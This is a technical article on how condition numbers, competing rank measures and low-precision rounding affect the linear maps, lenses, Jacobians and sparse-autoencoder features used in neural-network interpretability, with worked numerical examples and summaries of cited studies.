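# Numerical conditioning and low-rank structure in the linear maps used to interpret neural networks

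## Linear maps in interpretability and the measures of rank and conditioning

Mechanistic interpretability studies what a neural network's internal numbers represent and how one step of the computation uses the results of earlier steps. Much of this work on language models is linear algebra. A researcher multiplies a vector of internal numbers by a matrix and reads off the result, or studies the matrix itself to find which inputs it amplifies most and how many independent directions it effectively has. These matrices often have thousands of rows and columns. Findings about them, such as that a layer "compresses" or that a map has only forty directions that matter, can depend on the sample size, the precision of the arithmetic and the formula used to count directions, as well as on the network.

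Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports growing concern at Anthropic that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, and says this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect internal activations directly. Such a monitor can go wrong if it relies on a pattern produced by the calculation rather than the model.

### The residual stream, features and lenses

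A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Its length $d$, the width of the model, is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, and several thousand in larger models. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

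$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here the attention module (Attn) moves information between token positions, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. Because layers only add to the stream, $h_\ell$ equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. The equation omits normalisation, which rescales the vector before it enters a component. For any one input, normalisation is close to a linear map with a scalar factor, but the factor varies between inputs, so even the "linear" parts of a transformer are linear only for one input at a time.

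The unembedding matrix $W_U$ follows the last layer and has one row per vocabulary token. It maps the final residual-stream vector to one score per token, called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers look for features in the residual stream. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. In practice the structure is usually a single direction, given by a unit vector $\phi$. The dot product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. The strong version of this "linear representation hypothesis" holds that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, while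 the weak version holds only that some concepts are represented as directions. The weak version is enough for linear tools to be useful. But these tools return a direction for any concept a researcher asks about, including one that the model stores on a curved surface or doesn't store at all.

The logit lens applies $W_U$ directly to the activation $h_\ell$ of a middle layer, giving the scores $W_U h_\ell$ over the vocabulary. This assumes that the middle layer represents information in the same format as the final layer, which is often false. The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) by Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, first applies a learned correction for each layer, giving the scores $W_U(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$. The matrix $W_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ are trained to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to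 the model's final output.

### Which matrices researchers read

Some of the matrices are the network's own weights or products of weights. An attention head in the smallest GPT-2 model reads the 768-dimensional residual stream through a value matrix $W_V$ with 64 rows and writes back through an output matrix $W_O$ with 64 columns. The product $W_O W_V$ is a 768 × 768 matrix that anyone can compute without running the model.

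Other linear maps are fitted to data. Examples are the tuned lens and the linear probe, which predicts a property such as sentiment from an activation. In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) fitted maps from each layer to the next. They ran four models on 2,000 sequences of Wikipedia text, stacked the activations of layer $i$ as the rows of a matrix $H_i$, subtracted the column means, and solved for the matrix $T_i$ that makes $H_i T_i$ as close as possible to $H_{i+1}$ in total squared error. Because $T_i$ is estimated from activations rather than taken from the network itself, it depends on both the network and the Wikipedia text, and a different corpus would give a different $T_i$.

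A Jacobian needs no fitting. It is the matrix of derivatives $\partial h_{\text{later}} / \partial h_{\text{earlier}}$, and it gives the effect of a very small change in an earlier activation on a later one for a particular input. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens, which instead uses an average of Jacobians over many token positions.

The covariance matrix of a set of activations isn't a map between layers at all. It describes the shape of a cloud of points. With $N$ activations $h^{(n)}$ and mean $\mu$,

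$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (h^{(n)} - \mu)(h^{(n)} - \mu)^\top ,$$

and its eigenvectors are the axes of the cloud, its eigenvalues the variances along them. Researchers summarise covariances with the same formulas as maps, which is convenient and also (see below) a reliable source of confusion.

### The singular value decomposition

Take all input vectors of length 1, which together form a sphere, and apply a matrix $A$ to each. The results form an ellipsoid, flattened in some directions and stretched in others. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ are the half-lengths of its axes. The left singular vectors $u_i$ point along those axes, and the right singular vectors $v_i$ are the inputs that land on them, so $A v_i = \sigma_i u_i$. The $v_i$ are at right angles to one another and so are the $u_i$. Written as a factorisation,

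$$A = U \Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top ,$$

where $U$ and $V$ have the singular vectors as columns and $\Sigma$ has the singular values on its diagonal. Every matrix, square or not, has a decomposition of this kind.

A 2 × 2 case can be checked by hand. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ goes to $(3,9)/\sqrt2$, whose length is $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.7$. The input $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ goes to $(3,-1)/\sqrt2$, whose length is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$. Both the inputs and the outputs are perpendicular pairs, so these are the singular vectors, and 6.7 and 2.2 are the singular values. (The eigenvalues of this matrix are 5 and 3. For a matrix that isn't symmetric the two sets of numbers generally differ, and the eigenvalues can badly understate how much the matrix stretches things.)

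The singular value decomposition is attractive for interpretability because each term $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ looks like a small mechanism that detects the direction $v_i$ in the input, multiplies by $\sigma_i$, and writes the direction $u_i$. But if several singular values are equal, their singular vectors are not unique, and any set of perpendicular axes in the space they span works equally well. A program will return one of these sets, so a researcher who looks up which tokens each vector favours may be interpreting an arbitrary choice of axes.

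The decomposition also gives the best approximation of a matrix by a simpler one. Keep the $k$ largest terms of the sum and drop the rest, and call the result $A_k$. The Eckart–Young theorem says that no other matrix with $k$ or fewer independent directions comes closer to $A$. Measured by the worst case over unit inputs (the spectral norm), the error is $\sigma_{k+1}$; measured by the root of the summed squared entries (the Frobenius norm), it is

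$$\lVert A - A_k \rVert_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i>k} \sigma_i^2}\,.$$

"Best" here means weighting all input directions equally, but activations are larger along some directions than others. If a model's activations are fifty times larger along $v_{30}$ than along $v_1$, dropping the thirtieth term can change the output more than dropping the first, even when $\sigma_1$ is ten times $\sigma_{30}$. The best truncated matrix in this sense may therefore approximate the original poorly on the inputs the network produces.

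### Conditioning, algebraic rank and numerical rank

The condition number $\kappa = \sigma_1 / \sigma_{\min}$ is the longest axis of the ellipsoid divided by the shortest. It matters when someone runs the map backwards. If $y = Ax$ and a researcher recovers $x$ from a slightly wrong $y$, then

$$\frac{\lVert \delta x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} \le \kappa \, \frac{\lVert \delta y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

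Suppose $A$ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, so that $\kappa = 100$, and the true input is $(1, 0)$, with output $(10, 0)$. An error of 0.1 in the second coordinate of the output is a relative error of 1%, but inverting $A$ then gives $(1, 1)$, an error of 100%. If the same error were in the first coordinate, inverting would give $(1.01, 0)$ and the error would stay at 1%. So $\kappa$ is an upper bound on how much inversion can amplify relative error. The actual amplification depends on whether the error lies along the weak directions, and random noise generally has some component there.

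The algebraic rank is the number of singular values that aren't exactly zero. If any are zero, the matrix has no inverse and $\kappa$ is infinite. Some papers then leave out the zeros and divide the largest singular value by the smallest positive one. *MLoRA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with low-rank updates, does this and warns that the result is meaningful only together with the rank. For example, a matrix with singular values 1, 1 and 0 has $\kappa = 1$ under this definition, the best possible value, even though it maps one of its three input dimensions to zero.

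Exact zeros are rare in practice. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, computed the singular values of 679 real networks, from brain wiring to food webs and social ties, and found algebraic ranks that were often close to the full dimension. They point out why: among matrices with real-valued entries, the non-invertible ones form a set of measure zero, so a random nudge to the entries almost surely destroys any exact zero. Rounding supplies such nudges whenever a computer stores numbers in a finite format. Hence numerical rank, the number of singular values above a threshold $\varepsilon$ that the researcher sets from the level of rounding or noise. A numerical rank without its $\varepsilon$ carries almost no information. (Part of the mathematical literature also uses "numerical rank" for what most people call stable rank, which is a different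 quantity.)

### Smooth counts of dimension

When rank is counted with a threshold, a singular value just above the threshold counts as a full dimension and one just below it doesn't count at all. Several formulas are meant to avoid this by weighting each direction in proportion to its size.

The stable rank is

$$\mathrm{srank}(A) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{\lVert A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A \rVert_2^2}.$$

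It measures total squared strength in units of the strongest direction, and small perturbations of the matrix barely move it.

The participation ratio, on squared singular values, is

$$\mathrm{PR}(A) = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}.$$

For a covariance matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the same formula becomes $(\sum \lambda_i)^2 / \sum \lambda_i^2$, because these eigenvalues are already squares (up to a constant, the squared singular values of the centred data matrix). If $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $n$. If one of the $n$ then shrinks a little, the ratio falls to between $n-1$ and $n$, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a "softer" lower bound on rank. The ratio also equals $r/(1 + s^2/\mu^2)$, where $r$ is the algebraic rank and $\mu$ and $s^2$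 are the mean and variance of the nonzero squared singular values, so it falls further below the rank as these values become more uneven.

In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a real-valued replacement for rank in signal processing, where minimising an integer is impractical. Their entropy-based effective rank turns the singular values into shares and takes the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

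$$\mathrm{erank}(A) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The shares use $\sigma_i$ rather than $\sigma_i^2$, which by itself gives small singular values more weight here than in the participation ratio.

Finally there is the variance-threshold count, the smallest number of leading directions that together hold a fraction $\theta$ of the squared total:

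$$r_\theta = \min\Big\{ r : \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i^2 \ge \theta \sum_i \sigma_i^2 \Big\}.$$

Strictly it isn't smooth, since it returns an integer, but people use it for the same purpose.

Suppose a 100-dimensional matrix has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. Its singular values sum to 109 and their squares sum to 199. Its stable rank is 199/100 = 1.99, its participation ratio is 199²/10,099 ≈ 3.9, and its entropy-based effective rank is about 88. The table compares this matrix with another 100-dimensional one, whose singular values are each 0.9 times the one before.

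| Measure | One value of 10, ninety-nine of 1 | Each value 0.9 times the last |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | 100 | 100 |
| Numerical rank, threshold at 5% of the largest value | 100 | 29 |
| Numerical rank, threshold at 20% of the largest value | 1 | 16 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 88 | 26 |
| Variance-threshold count, θ = 0.9 | 81 | 11 |
| Variance-threshold count, θ = 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Participation ratio (squared values) | 3.9 | 9.5 |
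| Stable rank | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Condition number | 10 | about 34,000 |

The measures disagree about whether the spiked matrix is low-rank, and also about which matrix has the lower rank. By entropy, the spiked matrix has over three times as many dimensions as the smooth one, but by stable rank it has fewer than half as many. Which of two layers has the lower rank can therefore depend on the formula, even when both calculations are correct. Conditioning is a separate matter. The spiked matrix is easy to invert despite its stable rank of only 2, while inverting the smooth one can magnify errors tens of thousands of times.

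The Eckart–Young theorem doesn't make "low rank" precise either, because the size of the approximation error depends on the norm. Approximating the spiked matrix by its top direction alone gives an error of 1 out of 10, or 10%, in the spectral norm, but $\sqrt{99/199}$, about 71%, in the Frobenius norm. The spectral norm measures the error on the worst unit input, where the approximation loses the entire output, a vector of length 1, which is small only relative to the top direction's gain of 10. The Frobenius norm reflects the error over inputs spread evenly in all directions, where the approximation loses about half of the squared output.

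It helps to see that these measures belong to one family. Let $q_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ be the share of the squared total in direction $i$, and consider

$$D_a = \Big(\sum_i q_i^{\,a}\Big)^{1/(1-a)},$$

with the sum over nonzero shares. At $a = 0$ this is the algebraic rank. As $a$ approaches 1 it becomes the exponential of the entropy of the squared shares (19.7 for the spiked matrix, against 88 for Roy and Vetterli's version on unsquared values). At $a = 2$ it is the participation ratio, and as $a$ goes to infinity it becomes the stable rank. Raising $a$ means ignoring more of the tail, and $D_a$ never rises as $a$ does. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) gives one instance of this ordering, that on the same shares the participation ratio never exceeds the exponentiated entropy, and Thibeault and colleagues prove a similar chain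 that runs from stable rank through entropy-based effective rank to algebraic rank.

The right measure depends on how much the small singular values should count, which varies with the question. They hardly matter when identifying the direction that dominates a readout. But when the question is whether information survives a layer, the stable rank can mislead, because it gives little weight to a direction with a gain of 1 next to one with a gain of 10, even though the weaker direction has survived perfectly well.

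For many spectra, the choice of measure matters less. *Connectivity structure and dynamics* also shows that when a spectrum decays smoothly, the participation ratio and the exponentiated entropy are both fixed multiples of the same underlying width. If the smooth matrix is very large, raising its ratio from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles the width. The stable rank then goes from 5.3 to 10.3, the participation ratio from 9.5 to 19.5 and Roy and Vetterli's rank from 26 to 53. Every measure ranks such matrices in the same order. The measures disagree when a spectrum has a spike or a heavy tail. Entropy is more sensitive to heavy tails, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a paper on how varied language models' answers are, points out.

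That paper also identifies the mean as a very common source of spikes. If the average vector is not subtracted from a set of activations or embeddings, its direction can dominate the spectrum and push every measure that ignores the tail towards 1. The description of the measure should therefore include whether the data were centred.

### One name for several quantities

Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Roy and Vetterli use "effective rank" for the entropy formula, while *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses it for the participation ratio. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) uses it for the variance-threshold count, though the paper acknowledges that any choice of $\theta$ is arbitrary and also reports the entropy version and the stable rank. Fu and colleagues use it for the number of singular values above some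 fraction of the largest one, which is a numerical rank, and cite Roy and Vetterli for it. They also report the logarithm of Roy and Vetterli's quantity, under the name "transformation entropy". For the spiked matrix, these four definitions of "effective rank" give, in order, 88, 3.9, 81 at a 90% threshold, and either 1 or 100 depending on the cutoff.

"Stable rank" has a less obvious version of the same problem. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026), which tracks the covariances inside an image-processing transformer during training, computes it as $\sum \lambda_i^2 / \lambda_1^2$ from the covariance eigenvalues. This is the correct stable rank of the covariance matrix, but the eigenvalues are already squares, so the formula uses fourth powers in terms of the underlying data. For activations with the spiked spectrum, it would give 1.01, while the stable rank of the data matrix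 is 1.99. Both values are correct for their own matrices, but they are not directly comparable.

There is no natural cutoff for calling the effective rank of a single matrix of fixed size low, so Thibeault and colleagues suggest dividing it by the dimension. In their 679 networks, the stable rank was generally below 10% of the number of nodes. But they caution that effective ranks are often a non-negligible fraction of the dimension, and that assuming low rank without checking can oversimplify a system.

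### Where a low-rank pattern can come from

Even when the measure is named and the data are centred, a small value has three possible explanations, and we can't tell which one applies from the value alone.

Low-rank structure may come from the network itself. For an attention head in the smallest GPT-2, the product $W_O W_V$ is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its algebraic rank can't exceed 64 because everything the head passes on goes through 64 numbers. This limit holds for every prompt and at any precision.

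Low-rank structure may also come from the data. A researcher who collects activations only from cooking recipes will find a covariance with few large eigenvalues, since recipes resemble one another. The activations do lie near a low-dimensional subspace, but that finding applies only to recipes. News articles run through the same model could fill many more directions.

Low rank can also come from the calculation itself. Fifty activations of width 768, after centring, give a covariance matrix with at most 49 nonzero eigenvalues, regardless of the network or the text. Rounding, averaging, regularisation and the choice of threshold can have similar effects, which are usually harder to spot.

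In *CAST*, Fu and colleagues found that the effective rank of the fitted maps (their threshold count) drops sharply in the middle layers of GPT-2, Llama and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, then recovers. These models all generate text from left to right. RoBERTa, which reads whole passages at once, showed no such drop. They interpret the drop as an information bottleneck, in which middle layers compress their input. That may be right, but the count can also fall because the largest singular value grows. For example, if a map has one singular value of 4 and ninety-nine of 1, and the count includes everything above 20% of the largest, the threshold is 0.8 and the count is 100. If the largest value grows to 10 and the others stay the same, the threshold rises to 2 and the count falls to 1, although the map has lost nothing. RoBERTa's flat curve is evidence against the procedure producing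 a drop in every model, but the middle layers of the other three could still have a single very large singular value. Plotting all the singular values layer by layer would show whether the small ones shrank or the largest one grew.

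## Rounding error in activations, Jacobians and readouts

A computer stores each entry of an activation or a weight matrix with a fixed number of binary digits and rounds away the rest. Language models usually run in formats with few digits, because these take less memory and run faster. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the peak speed of one common 16-bit format is about thirty times that of the 64-bit format scientists traditionally use (Carson, 2026, *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*). In some calculations, the rounding error from these shorter formats is large enough to hide or imitate the effects that interpretability researchers look for.

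### Number formats and unit roundoff

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2: a sign, a significand between 1 and 2, and a power of 2 that multiplies it. The bits of the exponent set how large or small a number can be, and the bits of the significand set how finely the format can resolve it. With $t$ significant bits, neighbouring numbers between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ are $2^{e-t+1}$ apart. Rounding to the nearest one moves a number by at most half that gap, so the relative error is at most $u = 2^{-t}$, the unit roundoff. Carson gives the standard model of what happens in each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division:

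$$\mathrm{fl}(x \;\mathrm{op}\; y) = (x \;\mathrm{op}\; y)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u,$$

where fl stands for the result that the computer returns.

| Format | Significant bits | Unit roundoff $u$ | Largest number | $1{,}000 \times u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0039 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 3.9 |
| float16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.00049 | 65,504 | 0.49 |
| TF32 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.00049 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.49 |
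| float32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.00006 |
| float64 | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10³⁰⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ |

Bfloat16 keeps the whole exponent of float32 but reduces the significand from 24 bits to 8, which leaves between two and three decimal digits (*what is bfloat16 arithmetic*, 2020). Float16 resolves numbers eight times more finely but overflows above 65,504. Some Nvidia chips use TF32 inside matrix multiplications, rounding the significands of float32 inputs to 11 bits before multiplying. Depending on a setting in the software library, a calculation that a researcher believes is in float32 can therefore have the accuracy of float16.

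### Condition number times roundoff

Suppose a researcher solves $Ax = b$, for instance to find which activation $x$ would produce the output $b$. A good algorithm returns a vector $\hat x$ that solves a slightly different problem exactly, $(A+E)\hat x = b$, with $\lVert E\rVert$ about $u\lVert A\rVert$. Subtracting $Ax = b$ leaves $A(\hat x - x) = -E\hat x$, and therefore

$$\frac{\lVert \hat x - x\rVert}{\lVert \hat x\rVert} \;\le\; \lVert A^{-1}\rVert\,\lVert E\rVert \;\approx\; \kappa\, u,$$

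because $\lVert A^{-1}\rVert\,\lVert A\rVert$ is the condition number $\kappa$. The same rule appears in more general form in the documentation of the LAPACK linear algebra library, which Netlib hosts.

The last column of the table applies the rule at $\kappa = 1{,}000$. In float32 the answer keeps about four correct digits. In bfloat16 the bound is 3.9, which allows an error larger than the answer, so it guarantees no correct digit at all. A two-by-two case shows how this happens. Take

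$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.004 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2.004 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The condition number is about 1,000 and the solution is $(1, 1)$. Bfloat16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart, so 1.004 rounds to 1.0078. Just above 2 they are about 0.0156 apart, so 2.004 rounds to 2. The exact solution of the rounded system is $(2, 0)$, an error of 100%. If the matrix entry had been 1.003 instead of 1.004, it would have rounded to 1 and the matrix would have had no inverse.

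All the error in this example comes from rounding the numbers when they are stored, so converting the stored numbers to float64 before solving would still return $(2, 0)$. Higher precision helps only if it starts before that rounding.

The bound describes the worst case, and $\kappa u$ is a simplification. Carson notes that rigorous bounds often require $nu < 1$, where $n$ is the size of the problem. In bfloat16, this condition fails once $n$ reaches 256, well below the width of the smallest GPT-2. Probabilistic analysis can replace $n$ by $\sqrt n$, and GPUs usually multiply bfloat16 numbers but keep the running sum in float32. Ordinary matrix products are therefore much more accurate than the worst case suggests, but the factor $\kappa$ is harder to reduce.

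### Updates that vanish and singular values that appear

Between 512 and 1,024, bfloat16 numbers are 4 apart. If one coordinate of the residual stream holds 600 and a layer adds 1.5, the exact sum of 601.5 rounds to 600, because 600 is nearer than 604, and the update is lost. Ten layers that each add 1.5 still leave the coordinate at 600 instead of 615. This is called swamping, or stagnation, which *Numerical Features of Low-Precision Mathematical Hardware* defines as $\mathrm{fl}(a+b) = a$ when $a$ is much larger than $b$. Float16 would store 601.5 exactly. Coordinates this large occur in some language models, where a few are hundreds of times larger than the rest.

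Swamping removes something real. Rounding can also add structure that isn't there, and algebraic rank is where this shows most clearly. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank one, since the second row is three times the first. Bfloat16 can't represent 1/3 and stores 171/512 instead. The determinant changes from 0 to −1/512, and the singular values are now about 3.3 and 0.0006, so the stored matrix has rank two.

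The same thing happens to almost any rank-one matrix, apart from those whose entries all fit the format exactly. Rounding changes each entry by at most $u$ times its size, so the error matrix has a Frobenius norm of at most $u\sigma_1$, and no singular value can move by more than that. A large rank-one matrix stored in bfloat16 will therefore generally have full algebraic rank, but all its singular values except the largest come from rounding and are below $\sigma_1/256$. How far below depends on the statistics of random matrices. Similarly, computing $W_O W_V$ in float32 for a head in the smallest GPT-2, and then its singular values, will usually give 768 nonzero values, of which all but 64 are rounding error.

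*Small singular values can increase in lower precision* (Boutsikas, Drineas and Ipsen, 2023) proves lower bounds on this increase and checks them numerically. In its leading example, converting a tall matrix from float64 to float32 can raise the smallest singular value from about $10^{-16}$ to about $10^{-8}$, while the large singular values barely change. A nearly singular matrix can therefore look better conditioned when it is stored less accurately. This improvement gives no information about the network, because the singular vectors for the raised values come from the rounding.

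Products of Jacobians can also lose weak directions to rounding error. Suppose one direction shrinks by a factor of 0.7 per layer relative to the strongest. After twenty layers, its relative gain is about 0.0008, which is smaller than bfloat16's unit roundoff. If the two directions share matrix entries, as they usually do, rounding errors in the strong one can then completely hide the weak one. The weak direction would still be clearly visible in float32.

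### Why batch size changes the output

When each addition is rounded, the order of the terms can change the sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then rounds up to 1.0078 in bfloat16. If 1 is added earlier, rounding removes each small number and the result is 1. In float32, both orders give the same result.

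Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and a graphics processor divides the work among many cores. Outputs can vary because the order of addition changes with the batch size, the number of inputs that the hardware processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave cores idle, so the software splits single sums among them and combines the parts afterwards. On a public server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, which no user can see or control. Yuan and colleagues give a version of another popular explanation, that cores finish in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this. The company repeated one bfloat16 matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor and got identical bits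 every time. It argues that a normal forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the largest difference between the two outputs was 1,669. The terms in the sum behind each output value have absolute values that add up to about two billion, so the difference is less than a millionth of that total. It is noticeable because the terms almost cancel, which leaves a much smaller output. Interpretability calculations have the same problem when they subtract two nearly equal activations, such as one from a normal run and one from a run with a small change.

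These differences can change the generated text. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different completions. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company replaced the standard routines with ones whose summation order doesn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

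Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by running four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in twelve set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two processor counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model had a standard deviation across set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a large spread is easy to get, and for another model float16 was slightly worse than bfloat16. Differences in the generated text are firmer evidence. On 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the first model's answers differed somewhere between set-ups in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32. When they stored the weights in bfloat16 but did all arithmetic in float32, fewer than 3.4% diverged, and this used about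 a third less memory than full float32. These results also fit Thinking Machines' explanation, since each set-up can fix a different order of summation without any race between cores.

Most of these flips start when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another they had 46.64% and 46.65%. A lens that reports only the top token at a middle layer has the same problem when two tokens have similar scores, so it is safer to compare the scores than the top tokens.

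### Errors in the model and errors in the analysis

A model served in bfloat16 computes a function that includes rounding. If a layer adds 1.5 to a coordinate holding 600, the coordinate stays at 600. A researcher who loads the same weights in float32 studies a slightly different model, in which the coordinate becomes 601.5. But saving activations to disk at lower precision than the model used, or computing a singular value decomposition in TF32, introduces errors that are not part of the model. So the forward pass should use the precision of the model under study, and everything after it should use higher precision.

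Weights released in bfloat16 convert to float64 without loss, as do activations from a bfloat16 forward pass if the researcher captures them before any further rounding. Saving activations from a float32 forward pass in bfloat16 loses information.

Jacobians don't fit this division neatly because a model that rounds is, taken literally, a step function, whose derivative is zero on each step and undefined at the edges. Automatic differentiation, the usual way to get a Jacobian, ignores the steps and differentiates the smooth formulas at the rounded activations. Finite differences, which divide the change in output by a small change in input, are distorted by the steps. For example, bfloat16 values near 600 are 4 apart. If a function copies a coordinate at 600, its true derivative is 1, but increasing the input by 1.5 gives an estimate of 0 because 601.5 rounds back to 600, and increasing it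 by 3 gives 1.33 because 603 rounds to 604. High precision is therefore the natural choice for a Jacobian even if the deployed model uses low precision. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used float64 to show that a modified Jacobian reproduces a model's output to a relative error below $10^{-13}$.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of selected attention heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, to 4-bit integers. They ran every measurement in float32, so any change had to come from the rounded weights. With ten heads rounded, those heads' direct contribution to the correct answer fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54 because other components compensated for much of the loss. The rounding was deliberately crude, so the sizes of these changes don't describe a well-made compressed model.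 Still, they show that a nearly unchanged output is poor evidence that the internals are unchanged.

### Interpretability results at more than one precision

Most of the evidence comes from quantization, which stores each number as a small integer times a shared scale. A four-bit integer can take 16 values. Quantizing the weights produces a different model, so an interpretation of the original may not hold for it.

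Duan (2026) tested how rounding a model's weights affects sparse autoencoder features in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers treat these directions as features. Duan kept the autoencoder fixed, rounded the model's weights, and counted a feature as surviving if its strengths on the same tokens before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9.

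| Bits per weight | Gemma-2-2B, features surviving | Pythia-70M, features surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 14.5% |

Many of the lost features are only degraded. At 6 bits no Gemma feature had a correlation below 0.5, and for Pythia, lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.8 raises survival from 62% to 80%. Weak features are the least likely to survive. In the quarter of Gemma features with the lowest peak activation, 5% survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Duan also reports that Gemma's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved by 5.6% at 7 bits while almost a fifth of its features degraded. But the unrounded model's perplexity was 459 under the main protocol and 46 under a second one, both very high for a model of this kind. There may have been a problem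 with the set-up, so I would rely more on the feature counts than on the comparison with perplexity.

Lens readouts seem less sensitive to rounding. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions. With 8-bit weights, the probability of the right answer followed nearly the same path through the layers as in the 16-bit model. With 4-bit weights, the right answer still emerged in the middle and late layers, though more weakly on questions that the compressed model got wrong, and with 2-bit weights it never appeared. They also compared the 50 leading singular directions of the activations with those of the 16-bit model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was above 0.8 at 4 bits and almost 0 at 2 bits.

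An overlap of 0.8 at 4 bits seems to conflict with Duan's 12%, but the models and rounding methods differ, and Zhou and colleagues' method chooses the rounded weights more carefully. The two studies also measure different things. The 50 leading directions hold over 90% of the squared total, while Duan's thousands of features include many weak ones, which rounding damages most. Coarser summaries can fail to show the damage at all. For example, *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that the number of dead neurons, those that never activate, stays largely the same at 8 and 4 bits.

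Rounding changes attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, much more in some models than in others. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) found that in image classifiers with 4-bit rounding, maps from an attribution method called LIME had a correlation of 0.984 with the originals for DenseNet-161, but only 0.283 for MobileNet-V2. For the same MobileNet, maps from another method, Grad-CAM, had a correlation of 0.748.

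Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, instead studied error introduced in the analysis by rounding saved activations. Feeding float16 copies of GPT-2's float32 activations to an existing sparse autoencoder barely changed the features, with an average correlation of 0.99997. But training a new autoencoder on the float16 copies, with the same random seed and data order, recovered only 60.6% of the original features.

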